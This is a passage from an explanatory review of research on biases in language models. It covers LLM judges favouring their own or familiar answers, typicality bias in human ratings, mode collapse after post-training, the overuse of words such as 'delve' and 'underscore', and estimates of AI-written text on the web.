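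People also like predictable answers, perhaps because those answers are often clearer, so the models' preference needs to be compared with theirs. The experiment could not include GPT-4, which showed the largest self-preference, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. The evidence for this explanation comes from small open models, mostly from 2023, and from a further test in which Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

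If familiarity is the cause, judges should also favour answers from closely related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with large and small models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), without letting any judge assess its own answers. A judge can look biased simply because its family is strong, so the paper compared different judges' verdicts on the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, an estimated family preference of 7.6 percentage points. The estimates for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

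Judges gave tokens from their own model family about twice the probability, on average, of tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the estimated preference for the judge's own family fell by 61%. They warn that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Models in the same family could share a preference for a certain style, for example, which would make the judge more likely both to predict an answer in that style and to favor it.

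The order of the answers was a bigger problem. Swapping the two answers changed the judges' verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge's on 78.8%. A judge with a stable preference that made only random errors would change its verdict on at most 50% of pairs, so the Gemma judge must often have chosen an answer based on its position.

Other results suggest that predictability only partly explains judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

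*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference in the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, it was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions, so predictability alone does not explain the programming result. Self-preference was also much stronger for answers that the judges recognised as their own.

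### Human stories and AI stories

A preference for predictable text would matter more in fiction, where readers often want to be surprised. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people posted on Reddit and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model Llama-3.3-70B and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who wrote them.

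| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |

The judge gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity and rated them higher than the human stories on all eleven qualities. People rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two, authenticity and elaboration, with no significant difference on the other nine.

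Tutone and colleagues also found that the judge gave lower scores to stories with higher perplexity on every quality, even surprise and originality. This correlation may not show a preference for predictable writing, because a judge that liked AI stories for any other reason would produce the same correlation if those stories were also more predictable. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation was very weak and in the opposite direction, but the judge gave nearly all of them the same scores, so there was little variation in scores to correlate with perplexity. Among the human stories, people as well as the judge tended to give lower scores to stories with higher perplexity.

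Translation may also have affected the human ratings. Raters could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so raters who read them in Italian were reading a model's choice of words. This may have made human and AI stories seem more alike to the raters than to the judge. The experiment shows that this judge favoured AI stories far more than the raters did, but it can't show that predictable wording was the reason.

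### Judges at different stages of training

All these judges were finished models. If post-training makes a model write more predictably, it might also teach the model to prefer predictable writing when it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The study tested each family's base model, a version trained on example answers (SFT) and a version trained on preferences (DPO). OLMo-2 also had a final version trained further on tasks with checkable answers.

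Each judge compared the same 200 pairs of very short stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for a verdict. They presented the two stories as A and B, ended the prompt just before the answer, and measured the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". They then averaged over both orders and fitted this equation:

probability of choosing a story = a + b × (difference in average surprisal) + c × (difference in log length)

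If b is negative, the judge tends to prefer the more predictable story. Including length separates that preference from a preference for long or short stories. The researchers also had to include the writing prompt when they calculated surprisal. The first tokens of any text are hard to predict without context, which makes short texts look unusual. Without the prompt, a "story" that was just the word "Silence" looked very surprising.

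A judge gives probabilities even when it can't do the task, so Nik Khah and Bahreini first checked that each one could recognise a story. They gave it 60 stories, each paired with the same words in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time, with the whole margin of error above 50%. The first two columns of figures show the results for two versions of the question. The last column gives b when the question was which story is better, with surprisal in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

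| Judge | Chose intact story: "more creative" | Chose intact story: "better" | b for "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 47% | 97% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 47% | 98% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% | +0.024 |
| Zephyr SFT | 13% | 88% | +0.023 |
| Zephyr DPO | 40% | 98% | +0.076 |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled story 87% of the time. The researchers think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". This is nearly the opposite of a preference for predictable text, and it is a problem for anyone who uses a small model to rate creativity.

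On the more reliable question, training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. OLMo-2's final judge had a b of −0.069, compared with −0.057 for its base model, and the two stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token. Training therefore raised its probability of choosing the more predictable story by about 0.012 × 0.40 ≈ 0.005, or half a percentage point. The best estimate of the increase was below one percentage point for every trained judge.

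These estimates are uncertain because the stories came from only ten writing prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini repeatedly resampled the prompts and could not rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points for an average pair, or about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. An increase of 5 points could matter on a leaderboard where models are close together.

The results weaken the idea that a model trained to write predictably will also learn to reward predictable writing. They don't contradict those of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished models with people and didn't test the effect of training. They also suggest that the preference isn't universal, since none of Zephyr's judges clearly favoured predictable stories. Training made Zephyr's judges more likely to choose longer stories whichever question they answered, but it had this effect on OLMo-2's judges only for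 the "creative" question.

The stories in each pair came from different stages of training, and later stages generally wrote more predictable stories, so it is hard to tell a preference for predictability from a preference for later-stage writing. When the researchers tried to separate the two among longer stories, OLMo-2's slopes moved close to zero. They therefore claim only that they found no growth in the preference, not that the judges like or dislike predictable writing.

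The two researchers also tried to create pairs of stories by the same model that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did, but some of the stories stopped making sense. In one, a river on a map "hasn't existed for centuries", but a paragraph later someone must have erased it. When the researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. A judge that marks down unpredictable stories may therefore be correctly marking down incoherent ones.

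No judge assessed its own family's stories, so the experiment didn't test self-preference. No people judged the 200 pairs, so we can't tell whether these judges like predictable stories more or less than people do. The models in both families are also small and old. Results from a judge with 7 billion parameters that can't reliably tell whether a story answers its prompt may not apply to the much larger models that developers use as judges in late 2026.

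### Favouring a name

A judge could also favour its own work because it knows, or has been told, that the work is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated authorship from wording with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, none of which the models had written, then judged its own and other models' choices. The models made recognisably different choices.

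When the prompt didn't say who had made a selection, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. This apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. But the same selection scored about 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model", regardless of who had made it.

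Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But this is an odd test of that explanation, because Wataoka and colleagues meant familiar wording, and here the wording came from a shared list. The results fit the idea that predictable wording and a label can each raise a score.

Labels can also slightly reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. This self-preference fell by about 8% when the judges could see which model had written each answer.

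In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether models link their own names with pleasant words, without giving them any text to judge. They gave a model a list of good words, such as *love*, and bad words, such as *hate*, and told it to write one of two names after each, for example *GPT* or *Gemini*. A model with no preference would match its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones about 50% of the time. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so between 87% and 98% of the time.

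When the researchers used GPT-4o through the API, where the model isn't told what it is, the preference vanished (51% to 53%). Adding a line that identified it as ChatGPT brought the figure back above 90%. When the line identified it as Gemini or Claude instead, GPT-4o gave the good words to that rival almost every time. Models also favoured "Kingo", an invented model, when told that they were Kingo.

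This preference is about affect, and familiarity can't easily explain it. GPT-4o's training data presumably contained the name *GPT* equally often whatever identity the prompt gave the model, and it never mentioned a model called Kingo. The effect also appeared in judgements with more at stake. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. The order reversed when it was told that it was Gemini.

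Lehr and colleagues say the pattern mimics human self-love but stress that it doesn't imply sentience. They argue that role-playing doesn't explain it, because the preference largely survived an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. But people generally speak well of themselves and their employers, and a model trained on their text could do the same under any identity in its prompt, even one described as neutral.

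### Does repetition make a claim more believable?

People rate statements they have seen before as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this the **illusory truth effect** and usually attribute it to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. *CogBias* (2026) cites a pooled estimate of half a standard deviation for the size of the effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reported the same effect in an early OpenAI model.

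*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer but small models. Each model played a social media user who read five feeds of four posts and could comment on each post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the model then rated it and three new statements from 1 to 7. Each of 100 statements was sometimes the repeated one and sometimes new, much as Zajonc rotated his words.

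The researchers also asked for ratings of importance, interest and sentiment. If repetition raised only the truth ratings, or raised them most, that would suggest an illusory truth effect. If it raised all the ratings, mere exposure would be a better description. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for repeated statements.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
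|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma's pattern comes closest to the human illusory truth effect, while Qwen's looks more like mere exposure. Repetition barely raised Llama's truth ratings and had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's, though GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as less interesting. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. The other posts in the feeds affected a model's rating of a statement about as much as the statement itself did.

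Even Gemma's result may not be due to familiarity. The model had five chances to respond to the repeated statement before rating it, and a model that had shared a claim might rate it as true to stay consistent with its earlier posts. The experiment also compared statements that appeared five times only with statements that had not appeared, so it can't show whether a single appearance would have had the same effect. Having the model only read the posts, then rate statements it had seen never, once or five times, would answer both questions.

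Repetition in a model's training text is the closer equivalent of long exposure in humans. *CogBias* cites research in which models were highly confident about incorrect information that appeared often in their training text.

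## Do the biases come from the training text or from human ratings?

Developers who want an assistant to write *underscore* less often could change the text it learned from, the example answers it imitated, or the ratings used to train it afterwards. Which change would help depends on where the preference for the word comes from. One explanation is that models pick up their word preferences from human writing. Another is that human raters add their own preferences, which training then magnifies.

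### What a text predictor absorbs

Suppose again that people writing "The shop will … trading in May" choose *begin* 60% of the time and *commence* 40%. Training a base model means lowering its average surprisal on text like this. If the model gives *begin* a probability of 0.6, its average surprisal on the missing word is 0.97 bits. At a probability of 0.5 the average is 1 bit, and at 0.9 it is 1.42 bits, because its surprisal is then high whenever someone wrote *commence*. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match people's choices, whatever made them prefer *begin*.

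*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) makes a general version of this argument. A language model approximates the probabilities of human text, and hidden processes in people's heads produce that text. Resnik thinks that because models approximate the text so well, they must also have captured important parts of those processes, including people's prejudices.

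Resnik's example is the word *nurse*. Nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what the word means. They are likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true at present. They are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse. All three facts appear in the training text only as patterns in which words occur together, and learning to predict text gives a model no way to tell them apart.

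Resnik is concerned with harmful bias, but the argument applies equally to harmless word preferences. The text shows that people write *begin* more often, but not why they favour it.

This account predicts that a base model will have roughly human preferences when researchers sample it at a temperature of 1. It doesn't explain why a model would choose *begin* 90% of the time, or why it would use some words far more often than people do.

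### Language bias or cognitive bias?

Torrielli (2024), in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon*, also traces the biases of models to their training text but objects to calling them cognitive biases. Torrielli argues that cognitive biases come from processes such as thinking, perception and memory, and that models have no cognitive abilities. Instead, they have a language bias, which they learn from statistical patterns in text.

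Torrielli's term fits the frequency effect fairly well, since a model, unlike a person, saves no effort by using common words. But the argument assumes that models have no cognition, which is much of what its opponents would dispute.

Resnik avoids the problem with a definition that applies to anything that turns inputs into outputs:

bias = 1 / KL(P(output | input) ‖ P(output))

KL again measures how far one distribution is from another. The less a choice depends on context, the larger the bias. A person or program that chose *begin* 60% of the time in every context would be infinitely biased. Resnik points out that bias in this sense can be harmless.

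Both researchers expect models to reproduce the biases in their training text, so they disagree less than their terms suggest. Calling something a language bias leaves open whether the model has learned a habit tied to particular words or a general rule. The tests with newly invented words suggest that it sometimes learns a general rule.

### Preferences that survive later training

If biases come from the training text, they should persist when developers change the later training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested this for 32 biases in judgement and decision-making in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of example answers, and ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

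Models with the same base model resembled each other more than models trained on the same examples. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by examples 0.028. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

Even 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same base still differed a good deal. The base models also showed little sign of some biases before they learned from examples. Both scored close to zero on one test of whether beliefs distort judgements about logical arguments. After their original developers trained them on examples, T5 scored 0.50, while OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction to the human one. The main experiment included no training on ratings and no test of word choice, so it supports the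 first account only indirectly.

Reward models provide a closer test because developers train them on ratings. In the earlier study of one-word answers, a Gemma reward model scored *love* highest and a Llama reward model scored *freedom* highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. To find the source of this difference, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used psychologists' lists of words about "agency", or achieving one's own goals (*freedom*, *success*), and "communion", or relationships with others (*love*, *family*).

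Researchers asked ten reward models 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. For the best thing, the models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the models built on Gemma did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The probabilities of the Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way before any training on ratings.

The researchers then trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical ratings and settings. With about 77,000 rated pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. With a different set of rated pairs, the gap became small only after roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because the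 training method preserved more of the base model.

A reward model's scores therefore combine its raters' preferences with its base model's, and preference training can pass both on to an assistant. But Christian and colleagues do not show that the base model's preferences are human ones. Llama and Gemma both learned largely from human text, yet their preferences for *love* and *freedom* differ, so they can't both match people in general. A preference from pretraining may reflect the text a developer chose.

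### Raters who like familiar text

Assistants often give much less varied answers than their base models, a problem known as **mode collapse**. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), assistants that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of runs. In some cases, two options' scores differed by more than 14 nats, making one over a million times as likely as the other. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve a 14-nat gap, but the likelier option would still be about 1,100 times as likely as the other.

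Researchers have mostly blamed training methods for mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which also proposes a prompting remedy, argue that the ratings themselves contribute, because raters have a **typicality bias** toward familiar answers. They describe the score of an answer as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r_true is the answer's true quality. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives the answer, used as a measure of familiarity, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

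To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more predictable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07.

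With Llama's probabilities, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival would win about 59% of the time. The estimates fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness.

But two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and less predictable text is sometimes less coherent, as Nik Khah and Bahreini found with their stories. So α may partly reflect a reasonable preference for better answers.

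In another test with the same weakness, Zhang and colleagues gave five base models pairs of answers from four collections of ratings. The models gave a higher probability to the answer that raters preferred in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and the collection. But the researchers did not match the answers in each pair for correctness, and in one collection the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

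### How a bias in ratings narrows word choice

Preference training tries to raise the average score of a model's answers without letting the model move too far from where it started. In the standard form, the trained model π maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. Mathematicians can solve this exactly. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

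π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Zhang and colleagues put their formula for the score into this solution. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref to the power α/β. The probability of an answer is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, only the first part distinguishes them. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which raises the share of answers that were already likely and lowers the share of the rest. This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that the change is built into the model. The effect on *begin* and *commence* is as follows.

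| γ | Equivalent temperature | *begin* | *commence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 6.7 | 0.15 | 94% | 6% |

A γ of 2 means that α and β are equal. A γ of 6.7 combines the estimated α of 0.57 with a β of 0.1, which is only illustrative. The smaller β is, the more the model's choices narrow.

The figure of 6.7 is also misleading for a word in a long answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but their derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. If two 200-token answers differ only in whether they use *begin* or *commence*, the choice changes the log probability of the whole answer by 0.41 nats but the average by only 0.002. With the same α and β, the share of *begin* would rise from 60% to just 60.3%.

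For a one-word answer, the average and the total are the same, so the effect could be as large as the table suggests. But nobody has estimated α from one-word answers. The ratings are good evidence that people somewhat prefer predictable text, but weaker evidence that this preference is strong enough to cause mode collapse in essays and stories.

The formula also never changes the ranking of equally good options. *Begin* is already more likely than *commence* in the base model, and the formula only widens the gap. Typicality bias could therefore explain why an assistant overuses a word that its base model already tended to use, but not why it overuses one that its base model hardly ever used.

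### *Nuanced*, *firstly* and *underscore*

Assistants overuse some words that their base models hardly ever write. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020, taken from a biomedical research database. Each model wrote a little over two million words continuing the abstracts. The table shows how often some words appeared per million.

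| Word | Base model | Assistant | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nuanced* | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| *firstly* | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| *reliance* | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| *underscore* (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |

The percentages are imprecise because the base model wrote *nuanced* only about once, while the assistant wrote it more than 100 times. The topics of individual abstracts also affected the counts. *Radar* rose by 2,591%, apparently because only the assistant stayed on topic for a few abstracts about radar.

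The overall pattern is much more reliable. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the scientists who wrote the real second halves. For these words, post-training moved the model further from human usage.

Llama's assistant version was trained on both example answers and ratings, so this comparison can't separate the two. Juzek and Ward thought ratings were the more likely cause. They knew of no evidence that example answers lead to overused words. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), their earlier work also found no evidence that model architecture, the sampling method or the raw training text caused the overuse of words such as *delve*.

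To see whether people like these words, they had the assistant write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions containing notorious words such as *delve* and *realm*, then chose 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

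The preference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. High exclusion rates are common in online studies, but professional raters may skim too. If skimming makes people rely more on impressive words, the exclusions could have hidden part of the effect. If it makes their choices random, the effect among professional raters could be even smaller.

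The statistics are a bigger problem. The main test found a significant preference (p < 0.01), but it treated every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 and there were only 30 pairs. A second analysis allowed for this and reported a z-score of 33.2, but that score appears to compare the share with zero, when it should be compared with 50%. The score implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is not significant by the usual standard.

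Participants chose the version with more of the overused words only 46.6% of the time when it included *nuanced*, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as *delve* has done. Raters who worked on Llama before people associated such words with AI might have reacted differently, but the experiment cannot show that.

If raters do like these words, it isn't clear why. Juzek and Ward think people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. Many raters are also young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Some commentators have suggested the words are more common in the kinds of English that raters speak, but later research has not confirmed this.

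### What changes at each stage of training

Developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) before training it on preferences, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Three studies of open models found that more of the shift towards predictable, uniform writing came with SFT than with DPO, which suggests that raters' preferences are not the main cause.

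In their study of model judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the OLMo-2 and Zephyr models from each stage write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They measured the stories' surprisal with the other family's base model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had versions of Olmo 3 answer each prompt from 15 tasks 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They followed both Think, which reasons before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Parikh tested how often models gave the one-word answer most popular among the 105 models in the census.

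| Measure | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of OLMo-2's stories (base = 100) | 100 | 91 | 93 | 92 |
| Surprisal of Zephyr's stories (base = 100) | 100 | 75 | 76 | no further stage |
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Think (base = 100) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Instruct (base = 100) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Most popular one-word answer, OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |

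The largest change in every row came with SFT. DPO considerably reduced the variety of Instruct's answers, so preferences can matter too. Olmo 3 models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

The stories became very slightly less predictable to the outside model at the DPO stage, whereas typicality bias should have made them more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how much more predictable the stories were to OLMo-2's fully trained version than to its base model. This difference grew from 0.12 nats per token for SFT stories to 0.57 for DPO stories. DPO seems to have taught the model more of a particular style without making its prose more typical of text in general. More frequent use of words such as *nuanced* would fit that description, although the researchers did not count individual words.

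Parikh followed one such word, *serendipity*, through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B. When asked to pick any word, the base model never gave it in 199 answers. It was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after the final stage. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million training examples. Some of these 395 are artificial exchanges with a random-word tool, which returned *serendipity* more often than any other word.

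The pattern was different for ordinary categories such as trees and tools. Parikh compared the probabilities of about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. SFT did not raise that share, but it made the larger model more likely to give the answer its base version already favoured. Much of the preference for particular answers therefore comes from the training text, though SFT is much of the reason the model kept repeating them.

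These results don't rule out an influence from human ratings, because the stage at which a habit appears doesn't show whether people's preferences caused it. The examples that trained Olmo 3 Think came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and many of the examples for Instruct came from OpenAI's GPT models. These models had already been through post-training, so raters' preferences may have reached Olmo through the examples. Some of the preferences used to train Instruct also came from a GPT model acting as a judge.

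Training on examples doesn't always narrow a model's answers either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can have too much variety or too little afterward, depending on the model and the data. Karouzos and colleagues found that models lost more variety when the examples came from only two models than when they came from many sources.

Less variety in meaning also doesn't imply a smaller vocabulary. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Mode collapse and the overuse of particular words may therefore need separate explanations.

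Small open models may also be a poor guide to commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin construction similar to "not X, but Y". The construction appeared 0.94 times per 10,000 characters in human text, 2.4 to 8.7 times in text from commercial models, and 0 to 1.4 times in text from twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. If the open models never develop a habit, researchers can't use them to find the stage at which it begins.

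A better test would start with a model that had learned only from examples written by people. Researchers would train one copy on real human ratings and another on the same pairs of answers with the winners chosen at random. If *nuanced* became common only in the first copy's text, the raters' preferences would be the cause.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The training text best explains preferences that a base model already has, such as naming *oak* before other trees. Typicality bias can strengthen those preferences, at least in short answers. Neither explains why an assistant comes to favour a word that its base model almost never uses. Example answers written by other models can cause this, as *serendipity* shows, and so can raters who like the word even slightly.

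Under the formula for preference training, a slight preference among raters for words like *underscore* can make a model use them much more often. If people choose one version of a text over another 52.4% of the time, the difference between the two scores is ln(0.524/0.476) ≈ 0.096. Preference training multiplies the odds of the preferred version by exp(0.096/β). Suppose the preferred version is full of words like *underscore*, and the base model would write it 1% of the time. The trained model would write it 2.6% of the time with a β of 0.1, and 55% of the time with a β of 0.02.

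Both values of β are illustrative, and the 52.4% figure is uncertain. But the arithmetic shows how raters who are almost evenly divided can give a model a strong habit. The raters don't need to write that way themselves, because they only choose between two finished texts, and people often admire words they would rarely use.

Raters also usually compare one pair of answers at a time, so they can't mark a model down for overusing a word across many answers. *Underscore* may improve a single abstract but become tiresome by the hundredth that uses it.

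## How do these biases show in what people read and say?

Researchers can measure a model's habits across thousands of texts, even though nobody can tell from one abstract whether the scientist or a chatbot chose the word *underscore*. To do this, they often have a model revise texts that people wrote before chatbots were common, then compare the two versions word by word.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, did this with scientific abstracts, emails, student essays, Wikipedia articles and podcast transcripts. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they study five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and also look in human speech for words the models use unusually often.

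### Measuring a model's favourite words

For each word, the researchers take the share of texts that contain it at least once, p, so a text that repeats a word ten times counts only once. They add one to the number of texts with the word and to the total, because a word that never appears in the originals would otherwise give an infinite ratio. They then compare the odds, p / (1 − p), in the two sets of texts:

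log-odds ratio = ln[p_model / (1 − p_model)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

Suppose 9 of 999 original abstracts contain *delve*, and 199 of the 999 revised ones do. Adding one to each count and each total gives shares of 10/1,000 = 0.01 and 200/1,000 = 0.2. The odds are about 0.01 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is about 25 and its natural logarithm is about 3.2. A log-odds ratio of zero means the model uses the word in as many texts as people do, and a negative one means it uses the word in fewer.

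The table shows the odds ratios for *delve* in revised preprint abstracts. The last column converts them into the number of revisions that would contain the word if one original in 1,000 did.

| Model | Odds ratio for *delve* | Revisions containing *delve* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | about 380 to 1 | 27.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | about 100 to 1 | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | about 40 to 1 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | about 0.7 to 1 | 0.07% |

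The earlier models' word preferences were fairly stable, except for *delve*. They also changed little between prompts that asked the model to polish a text, improve it or rephrase it for clarity. GPT-5 no longer overused most of the words its predecessors had overused, and it used *delve* less than people did.

The type of text mattered more than the prompt, mainly because people's habits differ between types of text. People rarely write *underscore* in school essays, for example, but the models added it there too.

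### Telltale words go out of date

A list of words that identified chatbot text in 2024 will miss much of what chatbots write now. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. *Delve*, *intricate*, *realm* and similar words spiked in 2024 and then declined, while the papers' denser word choice and wider vocabulary persisted. The researchers doubt that authors were deliberately avoiding suspicious words, because only some of those words declined. They think newer models stopped producing the ones that declined.

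Tests of the models support this. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using *delve* and *intricate*, and that GPT-5 nano lacks the strong preference for *furthermore* found in the other models tested. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the words that five models favoured depended on the year of the model, not the company that made it. Five models are too few to settle the matter, but anyone who estimates chatbot use by counting *delve* could easily mistake a change in the models for a change in how much people use them.

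### Web pages, news and science

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English web pages archived between January 2021 and July 2026. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

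The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the rates of around 1% on .edu and .gov sites in 2026 may include many false alarms. The Pew Research Center also notes that its samples probably under-represent sites with paywalls or logins.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 words and phrases that AI models favour, such as *delve*, *tapestry* and *crucial*, on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The table gives half-year averages. The .com column covers pages of any age.

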